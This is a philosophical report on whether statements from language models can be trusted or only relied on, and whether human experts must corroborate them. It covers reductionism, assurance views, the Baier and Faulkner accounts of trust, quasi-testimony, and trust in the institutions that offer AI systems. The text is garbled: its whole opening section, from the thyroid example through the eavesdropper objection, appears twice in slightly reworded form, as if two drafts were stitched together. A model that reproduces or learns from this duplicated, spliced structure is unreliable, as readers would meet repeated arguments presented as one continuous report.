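# Expert Corroboration of AI Testimony in the Absence of Trust

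## What it means to take a source's word

The epistemology of testimony studies when and why a person may believe something because somebody else said it. Until recently, the speaker was nearly always human. Language models, programs that generate text in answer to a question, now give people advice on medicine, law and money that reads like an expert's, and philosophers disagree about how good a reason for belief this advice provides. Some hold that an AI system is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. One argument extends this view to a practical rule: an AI's statement only points towards a conclusion, and a human expert must confirm it independently before anyone relies on it.

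A patient who has felt tired and cold for months lacks the medical training to diagnose herself. Her doctor examines her and tells her that she has an underactive thyroid. A blood test points to the same condition, showing thyroid-stimulating hormone above the normal range and thyroxine below it. Given a typed description of her symptoms and history, a language model generates a paragraph stating that she has an underactive thyroid. Would the model's paragraph alone give her as good a reason to start treatment as the doctor's word alone or the blood test alone? *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) mentions a similar real case, in which a child with chronic pain saw 17 doctors and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT.

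In this report, testimony is a statement offered to someone as a reason to believe its content. The doctor's sentence is testimony, but the hormone reading is not, because an analyser measured a concentration and printed a number. The model's paragraph is harder to classify. "AI testimony" here means a statement in ordinary language that an AI system produces and that its reader takes as a report of how things are. The term leaves open whether such a statement is testimony in the full sense or only what some philosophers call quasi-testimony.

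### Why a person's word is a reason to believe

If a friend asks the patient why she believes her doctor, she might mention the doctor's medical degree, or that the doctor was right about her son's ear infection last winter. That is a reductionist's answer. Reductionists, whose tradition goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no outstanding reason to think the statement false. The positive reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony, so any justification testimony gives reduces to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global form, on which the hearer needs reasons to think testimony in general is reliable, from a local form, on which she needs reasons to think this speaker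 is reliable on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker is the best-known defender of the local form. Fricker (1994) argues against her opponents' claim that hearers cannot, as a rule, independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy.

The main worry about reductionism is that it requires more evidence than most people have. To confirm that Alice tells the truth, I may need Bill's word, and to confirm that Bill does, I may need Carly's, until the chain returns to Alice or goes on for ever. Small children learn from their parents long before they can judge how reliable their parents are. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Some critics also cite evidence from social psychology that people are poor at telling true statements from false ones. The patient faces a version of the first problem,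 because what she knows about medical degrees, licences and the clinic's reputation came mostly from other people.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what people tell her, without positive reasons for doing so, unless something counts against it. The patient may therefore simply believe her doctor. This view goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and C. A. J. Coady revived it in the 1990s. Reid compared testimony to perception, where nobody needs to prove that her eyes are reliable before believing them. He also argued that nature has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe, and some sense of when to withhold belief.

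The standard objection is that this licenses gullibility. In a 2008 example, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook and finds in it, in what looks like English, a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, yet believing it seems irrational. The example fits a language model rather well, because the finder understands every sentence but has no idea how the sentences were produced. Reid bases the presumption on facts about human beings, so a non-reductionist who wanted to extend it to a program would need other grounds.

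A third group of philosophers thinks both camps overlook what passes between the speaker and the hearer. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her statement a different kind of reason to believe from ordinary evidence. This is known as the assurance view. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, illustrates the difference with an example. If I see you get up from the couch and head for the kitchen, obviously to get another beer, I have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If you tell me there is, you also become answerable to me, and I have a right to complain if there is none.

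Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, holds that a speaker tells a hearer something when she asserts it intending him to gain an entitlement to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he does not treat her word as any reason to think so. Unless he doubts her watch, or whoever told her the time, she can fairly feel rebuffed. She could not feel that way about a passer-by who overheard her telling somebody else. Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust, which the hearer can accept or turn down. The speaker is also obliged to give her reasons if someone later challenges the hearer and he comes back to demand them.

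Critics ask what the invitation adds to the hearer's chances of being right. Suppose an eavesdropper hears the same sentence and knows the same things about the speaker. The speaker has not assured her of anything, yet her belief seems no less well founded than the addressee's. Graham points out that Moran has a reply that Hinchman does not share. Only the addressee has the right to complain, but anyone who knows that the right exists can infer that the speaker probably has good grounds, just as drivers can infer from police enforcement that most other cars will keep roughly to the speed limit. I think this reply gives the assurance a role in supporting belief but makes it less special, because the eavesdropper can rely on it too.

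## What it means to take a source's word

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies when and why a person may believe something because somebody else said it. Until recently, the speaker was nearly always human. Language models, programs that generate text in answer to a question, now give people advice on medicine, law and money that reads like an expert's, and philosophers disagree about how far that advice justifies belief. Some hold that an AI system is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. A further argument derives a practical rule from this view: an AI's statement only points towards a conclusion, and a human expert has to confirm it independently before anyone relies on it.

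A patient has felt tired and cold for months. Her doctor examines her and tells her that she has an underactive thyroid. A blood test shows high thyroid-stimulating hormone and low thyroxine, which point to the same condition. She types her symptoms and history into a language model, which generates a paragraph giving the same diagnosis. She has no medical training and cannot work out the diagnosis herself. Would the model's paragraph alone give her as good a reason to start treatment as the doctor's word alone or the blood test alone? *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) mentions a similar real case, in which a child with chronic pain saw 17 doctors and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT.

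Testimony here means a statement offered to someone as a reason to believe what it says. The doctor's sentence is testimony, but the hormone reading is not, because an analyser measured a concentration and printed a number. The model's paragraph is harder to classify. "AI testimony" will mean a statement in ordinary language that an AI system produces and its reader takes as a report of how things are. The term leaves open whether such a statement is testimony in the full sense or only what some philosophers call quasi-testimony.

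### Why a person's word is a reason to believe

The patient might say she believes her doctor because of the doctor's medical degree, or because the doctor was right about her son's ear infection last winter. A reductionist would give the same kind of answer. Reductionists, in a tradition dating to David Hume in the eighteenth century, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no outstanding reason to think the statement false. The positive reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony, so any justification testimony gives reduces to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a global form of the view, on which the hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, from a local form, on which she needs reasons to think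 that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker (1994) defends the local form against opponents who claimed that hearers cannot, as a rule, independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy.

The main worry about reductionism is that it requires more evidence than most people have. A hearer may need Bill to confirm that Alice tells the truth, and Carly to confirm that Bill does, and the chain eventually returns to Alice or goes on for ever. Small children learn from their parents long before they could compile a track record for them. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Some critics also cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at spotting false statements. The patient faces a version of the problem of confirming one source through another, because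 most of what she knows about medical degrees, licences and the clinic's reputation came from other people.

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons to believe what people tell her. She has a presumptive right to believe it unless something counts against it, so the patient may simply believe her doctor. The view goes back to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and C. A. J. Coady defended it at length in 1992. Reid argued that whatever reason there is to treat the senses as a basic source of justification, there is a similar reason to treat testimony as one. He held that people have a natural disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe, and some sense of when to withhold belief.

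The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it licenses gullibility. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook and finds in it, in what looks like English, a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, yet believing it seems irrational. The example, from 2008, isn't about computers, but it fits a language model rather well, because the finder understands every sentence without knowing how any of them were produced. Reid bases the presumption in favor of testimony on facts about human beings, so a non-reductionist who wanted to extend it to a program would need other grounds.

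A third group of philosophers, who hold the assurance view, thinks that both camps overlook what passes between speaker and hearer. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that a speaker who tells someone something assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes the utterance a different kind of reason to believe from ordinary evidence. Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, illustrates the difference with a man who gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously after another beer. Anyone who sees him has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he tells a guest that there is beer in the fridge, he also becomes answerable to the guest, who may complain if there is none.

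Under the definition in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005), a speaker tells a hearer something when she asserts it intending him to become entitled to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. Hinchman argues from an example in which a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he does not treat her word as a reason to think so. Unless he doubts her watch, or whoever told her the time, she can fairly feel rebuffed. She would have no such complaint against a passer-by who overheard her telling somebody else and also ignored her word. Hinchman concludes that telling is an invitation to trust, which the hearer can accept or decline. Telling also obliges the speaker to give her reasons if someone later challenges the hearer and he asks her for them.

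Critics ask what the invitation adds to the hearer's chances of being right. An eavesdropper who hears the same sentence and has the same background knowledge about the speaker has not been assured of anything, yet her belief seems as well founded as the addressee's. Moran's reply, which Hinchman does not share, is that although only the addressee has the right to complain, anyone who knows that the right exists can infer that the speaker probably has good grounds. Drivers can similarly infer from police enforcement that most others will keep roughly to the speed limit.

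That reply deals with the eavesdropper, but it makes an assurance look much like evidence. Graham says that for those who use "evidence" and "reason" interchangeably, an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence. If the doctor's assurance helps the patient because it makes the diagnosis more likely to be right, then the model's paragraph lacks one thing that raises that likelihood, and something else could in principle make up the difference.

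### Trust and reliance

The claim that nobody can trust an AI system depends on a narrow sense of "trust". In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) argues that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their good will. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Shoppers who learn that somebody has poisoned food in their local shop may have to keep buying there, and they can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow customers. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

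In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, Baier (1991) adds that trust is an alternative to vigilance. To trust people is to give them some discretion over one's welfare and to put off asking them to account for how they use it. This explains why trust is connected to checking. A patient who trusts her doctor lets the doctor choose which tests to order and does not check the answer.

Paul Faulkner, a philosopher who defends a form of the assurance view, distinguishes two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, one person depends on another to do something and predicts that the other will do it. In affective trust, she depends on the other and expects that her dependence will itself move the other to act. She is disappointed when predictive trust fails, but can feel betrayed when affective trust does. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner (2020) gives the example of a hearer who discovers that the speaker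 was guessing wildly and happened to be right. The hearer still feels let down, although her belief is true and no harm has come of it. From here on, this report uses "reliance" for the predictive attitude, whether its object is a person, a thermometer or a program. It uses "trust" for reliance plus the expectation that the source answers to the person who depends on it, so that a failure can be a betrayal.

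If the doctor made the diagnosis without reading the patient's notes, the patient would have a grievance even if her thyroid really was underactive. If the laboratory's analyser was faulty that day but still gave the right reading, she might complain to the laboratory, but it would make no sense to resent the analyser. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify with responsibility, commitment or good will. A patient relies on a physician's training and also trusts the physician to act in her interest, which nobody can demand of an instrument.

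On Faulkner's account, a hearer who trusts a speaker presumes that the speaker is trustworthy, and this makes it reasonable for her to take the telling at face value. Whether her belief has any justification beyond that depends on the speaker. If a doctor is bluffing, the patient's belief is reasonable but unjustified, and the situation may look exactly the same to her as it would if the doctor were not bluffing. Faulkner also grants that every telling gives the hearer a second, more modest reason to believe, the kind she gets from reading a thermometer, and that this reason remains if she withdraws her trust.

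### The argument for corroboration

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a computer adjusts these values so that the function gives a high probability to the word or word fragment that comes next in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further, rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that automatic checks mark as correct. When the patient types in her symptoms, the program computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Many current systems generate a long stretch of working first, or search for documents and add what they find. Training favours correct answers and her symptoms affect the probabilities, so the sentence about her thyroid is not arbitrary. But nobody can follow the steps well enough to see why the program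 gave this answer, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. Álvarez and Espinosa contrast such output with a recorded airport announcement, which a listener can almost always trace back to people who intended it and are responsible for it.

The following argument for requiring a human expert is reconstructed from several authors, and someone who accepts one premise need not accept the others.

1. A person may believe a statement without checking it only if she trusts the source or has independent grounds for thinking it reliable.
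2. Nobody can trust an AI system.
3. Without trust, an AI system's statement is only a statistical indication.
4. A statistical indication is not yet evidence for the particular claim.
5. Calibration gives instruments the missing grounds, but AI systems lack them.
6. Independent human experts can supply those grounds.

Therefore, reliance on AI testimony requires corroboration by independent human experts.

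Non-reductionists will object to premise 1, at least where the speaker is human. Faulkner comes close to accepting it. Summarising his book in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012), he argues that because speakers want influence while hearers want information, a hearer needs a particular reason to believe any given piece of testimony. He argues that trust can be such a reason.

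Premise 2 has more explicit support. A short article in The Conversation argues that ChatGPT is not a moral agent, cannot take responsibility for what it says, and so offers no assurance. Álvarez and Espinosa reach the same conclusion by considering sanctions. A human witness fears losing credibility, but a program is not harmed by losing it, so only predictive trust remains. Yet the article in The Conversation accepts that people may sometimes be justified in relying on ChatGPT, and Álvarez and Espinosa recommend restraint and respect for expertise rather than a compulsory second check. They also give a model's output the same value as any instrument's output, such as a tsunami alert, which premise 5 denies. Durán and Pozzi report that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system.

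Two terms in premises 3 and 4 need defining. A statistical indication is a sign that makes a claim more probable only because claims of that kind are usually true when the sign appears. Premise 4 requires evidence to have some connection with the particular fact, since the premise is plainly false if anything that raises a claim's probability counts as evidence. Faulkner borrows a definition of this kind from the philosopher of science Peter Achinstein. A fact *e* is potential evidence for a hypothesis *h*, given background *b*, if (a) *e* and *b* are true, (b) *e* does not entail *h*, (c) the probability of *h* given *e* and *b* exceeds some threshold *k*, and (d) the probability of an explanatory connection between *h* and *e*, given *h*, *e* and *b*, also exceeds *k*. A high success rate satisfies (c) but not necessarily (d).

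The model's paragraph may pass even this stricter test. If the patient has an underactive thyroid, it causes her tiredness, she types that she is tired, and what she types shapes the answer. Premise 4 is also in some tension with premise 1. For the local reductionist, the reason to believe a friend is that the friend usually tells the truth about this sort of thing, which is a success rate. If success rates cannot support belief in a particular statement, much ordinary human testimony loses its support along with the model's.

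Premise 5 rests on the idea that a laboratory can measure its analyser's error by running samples of known concentration, while a user of a language model has no comparable test to cite. Álvarez and Espinosa imagine questioning someone who believes a claim because Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, produced it. The person says that Bard is very reliable and, when asked how they know, that it has a good database. Asked how they know that, the typical user soon runs out of answers, but it does not follow that a developer or a hospital would.

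There is also a gap between premise 6 and the conclusion. Even if experts can supply the missing grounds, it doesn't follow that only experts can. The argument depends on this stronger claim, and none of the first five premises supports it.

The conclusion has three versions of different strengths. The strictest requires an expert to corroborate every statement. Corroboration is support from a second source whose verdict does not depend on the first, so a doctor who skims the model's answer and approves it has not corroborated it. The doctor would have to reach a diagnosis separately, and the patient might then have little reason to consult the model. A more moderate version requires corroboration only when the stakes are high, such as before she starts years of thyroid tablets, but not when she wants to know which foods contain iodine. The weakest version requires experts to corroborate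 the system as a whole by testing it on many cases whose answers they have established separately. Patients may then rely on individual answers that no one has checked.

These versions need different support. If premise 4 is true, testing the whole system does not help, because it yields only a success rate, even over ten thousand patients. The argument then supports either the strict version or none of them. The moderate version requires an extra premise, that a person needs stronger grounds when the consequences of being wrong are more serious. Anyone who finds the weakest version sensible has in effect rejected premise 4.

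A reductionist can reach a similar demand without appealing to trust. On the reductionist view, the patient needs positive reasons that don't themselves rest on testimony to think that the model is reliable about thyroids. She has never compared its answers with the facts, and fluent prose is no guide to accuracy, so she should not believe the paragraph as it stands. This would hold even if AI systems turned out to be perfectly good objects of trust, so the argument does not need premises 2, 3 and 4. The patient still needs grounds for belief, which an expert's separate diagnosis could provide, and a well-documented record of the system's performance might too.

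This shorter route also relies on testimony. When the doctor confirms the model's diagnosis, the patient learns of it by being told, so she needs grounds for accepting the confirmation too. Reductionists can answer that she has better grounds for believing doctors than programs, from years of treatment that worked or failed to work. That may well be true of most patients today, but it depends on their experience, which could change. By the same reasoning, a patient who has a long record of checked answers from the model but met her doctor this morning would have more need to corroborate what the doctor says.

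## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

According to premise 2 of the argument, nobody can trust an AI system. "Trust" here means more than reliance, so it is narrower than the sense in which people say they trust their cars. If a language model tells the patient that she has an underactive thyroid, the question is whether she can expect it to answer to her for that statement. Philosophers who deny that she can give different reasons. Some say that a program cannot take responsibility for a statement, or that it has nothing to lose by being wrong. Others say that it is not subject to the social norms that keep human speakers honest, or that it does not believe what it tells people. It matters which reason is right, because some of them depend on features of present models that later ones may not share.

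### Answering for what one says

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from an older problem in the ethics of AI, the "responsibility gap". When a machine does harm that no human could have foreseen, it seems unfair to blame a human and pointless to blame the machine. They argue that the same problem affects statements:

1. To assert something is to perform an action, and speakers are responsible for their assertions as they are for their other actions.
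2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their output is not testimony.
4. So the output gives nobody a reason for belief by itself. Either a human being vouches for it or it is worthless as evidence.

Step 1 comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a claim gets its meaning from what it commits a speaker to. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper should also say that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium, and other people may ask for her reasons. She is also committed to acting accordingly. If a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a toy and running, he doesn't really mean it, because he hasn't grasped what follows from it.

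Sparrow and Flenady draw on Wittgenstein to support step 2. They argue that holding someone responsible makes sense only if she could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that people tell remorse from irritation by faces and voices. Nobody knows what would count as remorse in something that looks like a filing cabinet. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this argument is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would support step 2 equally well.

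In a footnote, the paper grants that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured, but says that it could not stop when a light turns red, or be responsible for failing to. The claim about stopping has aged quickly. Whether a program stops at a red light depends on what engineers connect it to, and driverless cars, which the paper mentions, do stop. The claim about responsibility still holds, because a person hit by a driverless car that ran a red light has a grievance against somebody other than the car.

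Step 4 is harder to accept. Brandom imagines a parrot that has been trained to squawk "That is red!" in front of red things and does so reliably. He grants that a listener may infer from the squawk that something red is there, as she might from a photocell. But she can reason only from the fact that the parrot squawked, because it has made no claim. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like this. They allow that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track something, and form beliefs on that basis, provided that the person is responsible for doing so. This concession leaves little of step 4 except a claim about who is to blame, because a squawk that supports an inference to something red has some value as evidence.

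### Having something to lose

Álvarez and Espinosa's argument about sanctions draws on a 2023 draft of *AI Assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025). On this account, a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and others can sanction it for getting them wrong. Sanctions require that the audience keeps track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think a language model could meet the first two requirements. They deny that losing credibility could be bad for the model, because it has no beliefs or desires that would make the loss matter, although the company that sells it may suffer.

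How much this shows depends on what sanctions are for. If they are meant to keep speakers accurate, sensitivity to correction is enough. If developers find that a model misdescribes thyroid disease, they can train it further, and the correction takes effect whether or not anything is bad for the model. Fear of disgrace matters among people because they can choose to lie, and a threat can influence that choice.

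Perhaps the condition is instead meant to ensure that a speaker puts something of her own at risk. No amount of accuracy would then be enough, but the condition might also exclude some people. A dying witness who no longer cares what anyone thinks of her can still tell the police who shot her. The obvious reply is that she takes part in a practice in which speakers usually care about their credibility, even if she no longer cares about hers.

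Álvarez and Espinosa argue that trust in an expert depends on the practice she belongs to. Their model is science, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942 as having an "ethos" of values that bind its members, backed by a system of rewards. Scientists accept results they could never check themselves because the colleagues who report them work under these values and rewards, and an expert has her standing because her peers have validated it. Álvarez and Espinosa reason that a hearer may accept an expert's word because the community can challenge how she came to believe it. A language model was trained on what such a community wrote, but it is not a member anyone can hold accountable. They add that people are good at pretending that it is. Someone can treat ChatGPT as an astrophysicist in a game of make-believe and pick up true beliefs about black holes, but outside the game she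 can defend them no better than the person who believed Bard.

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case from everyday arguments between people. Someone who publishes a claim stakes some reputation on it. Readers roughly track how often she is right on different subjects, and they can ask her what she meant and which alternatives she rejected. They can also trace claims to their origin. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has only one witness, though he thought he had two. TsviBT objects that text from language models consists of unsourced summaries of consensus, which hide where claims came from. Systems that search for documents and link to them do better on this point, at least when the links support the text.

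Commenters on the essay disputed its claim that no mind is investigating anything behind the text. One pointed to a model that had written code and corrected itself while solving a science problem. TsviBT answered that the investigations that matter are those that produce new concepts, and another critic thought this stretched the ordinary meaning of "investigation". A different commenter said that publishing a model's text as one's own is bad manners, but that nearly the same applies to hiring a human ghostwriter. If so, TsviBT is objecting partly to misattribution.

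The most useful comment compares two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving a number when it's even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd, always leads to 1. The other contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, collected from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a language model turned out to have produced both, the number would be worth as much as before, since anyone with a computer could check it, but the accounts would be worth nothing. The patient's diagnosis lies somewhere between the two. She can't check it by reading it, but it doesn't depend on anyone having witnessed an event, and a blood test can confirm or refute it.

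### Believing what one says

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects such as parachutes, and argues that generative AI deserves neither. Pritchard argues that it should not be trusted as an object because even a usually accurate model could easily have been wrong. To be trusted as a person, an informant must, at a minimum, present what she believes to be true. A liar who says something true by mistake still betrays her listener. Pritchard argues that generative AI has learned to mimic thought and reasoning from enormous amounts of human text but does not understand the language it produces, so, like a thermometer, it can neither believe nor disbelieve what it presents. Pritchard attributes trusting it as one would a person to the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, in which humanlike output leads people to assume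 humanlike thought.

Pritchard supports the belief condition with an example from Jennifer Lackey. A creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution very well because that is her job, but she believes none of it and keeps this to herself. Pritchard imagines a pupil who was raised as a creationist and gave up that belief because of these inspiring lessons. The pupil would surely feel betrayed on finding out what the teacher really thinks.

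Lackey used the teacher example to make a different point. She holds that people learn from what speakers say rather than what they believe, so the pupils can come to know about evolution from someone who doesn't believe in it and therefore doesn't know it herself. Her point is compatible with Pritchard's, and Pritchard agrees that the pupils "can and should rely" on what the teacher tells them. Together, the two points are awkward for the argument for corroboration, because the teacher's statements are a good basis for belief even though she fails the condition for trust.

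One might object that the pupils really depend on the biologists behind the textbook, who do believe in evolution, and that the teacher only passes on what they say. A language model also draws on human authors, but it recombines what they wrote, and perhaps none of them ever had a view about a patient with this history. The teacher's case shows that a source can be worth relying on even if it doesn't believe what it says, but it doesn't show that a language model is such a source.

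The claim that models merely mimic reasoning is disputed, as Pritchard acknowledges in a note. Part of the evidence for it is that a change of pixels that no human eye can detect may turn a model's accurate description of a picture into nonsense. This is good evidence that models don't see pictures as people do, but it doesn't show that they have nothing like beliefs. People experience visual illusions too, and these don't show that people have no beliefs about what they see. Pritchard also notes that models usually withdraw an invented fact as soon as a user objects, which suggests indifference to the truth, though an anxious employee may do the same. Training involves more than imitation, since developers reward correct answers whether or not any human would have produced them.

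If models turned out to have beliefs, Pritchard's argument against trusting them as we trust people would lose its main support. Pritchard applies it only to generative AI in its current form and leaves open that later systems might understand what they present. Sparrow and Flenady's argument would be less affected, because a system that had beliefs but could not be held responsible would still not answer to the patient, which is what trust requires beyond reliance.

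### Between a person and a thermometer

Several philosophers think that the choice between person and instrument is too crude. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses an airport announcement that an employee makes over the loudspeaker and a computer later makes in the same words. Freiman and Miller ask why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion, when the message has the same function both times and passengers learn from it in the same way.

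Freiman and Miller call the computer's announcement quasi-testimony. They define a machine's linguistic output as quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if it meets two requirements. The machine's makers must have designed it so that receiving the output is, for the audience, sufficiently like receiving testimony. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in that context. An ECG trace does not qualify, because it isn't language. The matching attitude is "quasi-trust", in which the passenger predicts from past performance that the announcement will be right and also holds it to a standard, as she would an employee's announcement.

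The philosophers Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler proposed a stricter test: a machine can assert something only if it can be insincere. Bernard Williams had argued in 1973 that a machine that prints a falsehood has merely broken down. Nickel replied that designers can program a machine to mislead. Freiman and Miller give the example of call centres, where an automatic message may tell a caller she is third in line just to keep her from hanging up. They still reject the test, because it would exclude honest airport announcements.

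Wheeler also defends the more ambitious view that robots can testify. He asks why a machine can't testify if Lackey's teacher can do so without believing what she says. Lackey holds that only persons testify, because they have intentions, desires and motives. Wheeler responds that Lackey accepts that eavesdroppers can gain testimonial knowledge from speakers who never intended to inform them.

Sanford Goldberg raises a different objection. He argues that how responsibly a human speaker behaves affects how well justified her hearer's belief is, whereas a thermometer has no conduct that could have this effect. Wheeler answers with the example of Jim, a burglar who sells a stolen diamond to Jill, a trader who asks no questions. Both do wrong, but they break different rules, and Jim's guilt for the theft does not pass to Jill. Wheeler concludes that the rules for speakers are likewise separate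 from the rules for believers. The analogy is imperfect, though, since Jill's claim to the diamond is defective precisely because Jim stole it. A belief might likewise be defective because of how its source behaved.

In 2020 Freiman and Miller listed four differences between machine and human assertion. Machines could not be playful, kept to scripts and narrow contexts, lacked moral worth, and made errors that no person would make, such as charging a man's card 81 billion dollars for a tank of petrol. They said unscripted and playful machine speech would require them to rethink the concept, and language models now joke and change the subject without a script. Álvarez and Espinosa think moral worth is the difference that matters. They reject the term "quasi-testimony" for language models because they find the resemblance superficial and the output too unpredictable to fall under the norm that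 governs airport announcements.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, responds by separating the machine case from the human one. Theories of testimony normally assume that a testifier has intentions, is open to normative assessment and can be an object of trust. Freiman accepts that machines have none of these features and defines a new category, "AI-testimony", which doesn't require them. It has three conditions:

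- The output states a proposition, or the audience can infer one from it.
- An AI system generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it is, to the audience, like receiving testimony from a person.

The patient's paragraph easily meets the definition of AI-testimony, but a defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads does not, because no AI system composed it. The definition does not cover when anyone should believe AI-testimony. In its formal version, a person gains knowledge from AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this would count a model's lucky guess as knowledge, because it does not require the model to be reliable.

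In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories help much. In one example, a student asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, then chooses one of the essays and hands it in. The professor realises that a program wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Freiman's definition might exclude the essay because a human selected it. Bell recommends keeping the old concepts and reasoning as if the AI system were a human testifier. A conclusion about people carries over to the system only if it depends on features that the two share. People and AI systems both have track records and can be opaque to laypeople, for instance, but only people can be sincere or proper targets of resentment.

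According to Bell, Amber Ross uses this method in a 2024 paper. Ross starts from three minimal conditions for deferring to an expert: the layperson has not done the expert's reasoning, could not do it, and cannot assess the evidence. In Ross's version for AI, people may defer to an opaque model only if neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, transparent models are not practically capable of it, and nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available. These conditions are quite hard for the patient to meet. A simple rule about hormone levels is a transparent model, so once she has her blood results she may not be justified in deferring to an opaque one.

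Bell says that whether it is correct to defer to an expert does not seem to depend on the expert's intentions or ability to take part in trust relations. A defender of premise 3 believes that trust does depend on them. The method therefore can't settle the dispute, but it shows that someone can accept premise 2 and think little follows from it.

Petruzella (2025) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that ordinary users already argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed by evasive answers, which nobody does with a thermometer. In the philosopher Edward Craig's terms, they treat the system as an informant and not as a mere source of information. But if a model writes "I find this problem interesting", the same users dismiss the sentence as a product of training, although training equally explains the model's sentence about the date of the Battle of Hastings, which they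 accept. Petruzella argues that people who treat outputs as assertions take on the rules that govern assertion, and cannot drop them for one subject without a principled reason.

This argument also draws on Brandom, whose work Sparrow and Flenady use to conclude that machines cannot assert anything. For Brandom, a status such as "good chess player" depends on recognition from people whom the player in turn recognises as good judges of chess. Users can recognise a model by treating it as an informant, but whether the model can recognise them in turn is the point in dispute, so the users' behaviour does not refute premise 2.

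Petruzella considers the objection that a model's factual statements, such as those about history, can be traced through its training text to the work of historians, while its reports of its inner states can't be traced to those states in a comparable way. One reply is that people accept the factual statements because they can check them, not because they have traced their origins. That seems right, but it describes reliance rather than trust. Baier saw trust as an alternative to vigilance, and someone who accepts a source because she can check it is still vigilant.

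### Trusting the people behind the system

If the program cannot answer to the patient, perhaps its developer or the hospital that offers it can. Freiman recommends directing questions of intention, responsibility and trust to the people and institutions behind the technology. This fits an established view that trusting a bridge means trusting the people who built and maintain it. The patient can trust a hospital in the full sense, and would have reason to feel betrayed if it gave her a model it had never tested.

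One difficulty is whether the hospital vouches for each of the model's claims or only for its general reliability. Freiman and Miller discuss a father, Sam, who finds with a thermometer that his daughter's temperature is 38.2°C. The manufacturer vouches that its thermometers generally work, but not that this child has this fever. If Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she vouches for that very claim. Freiman and Miller reply that people who pass on messages don't do this either. A constable on patrol sends to ask how his wife is, and both the question and the answer, "She's fine", pass through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour. The paperboy is responsible for repeating the message accurately, not for its truth. But in this chain the wife herself said that she was fine, whereas perhaps nobody has ever said that the patient in the model's paragraph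 has an underactive thyroid.

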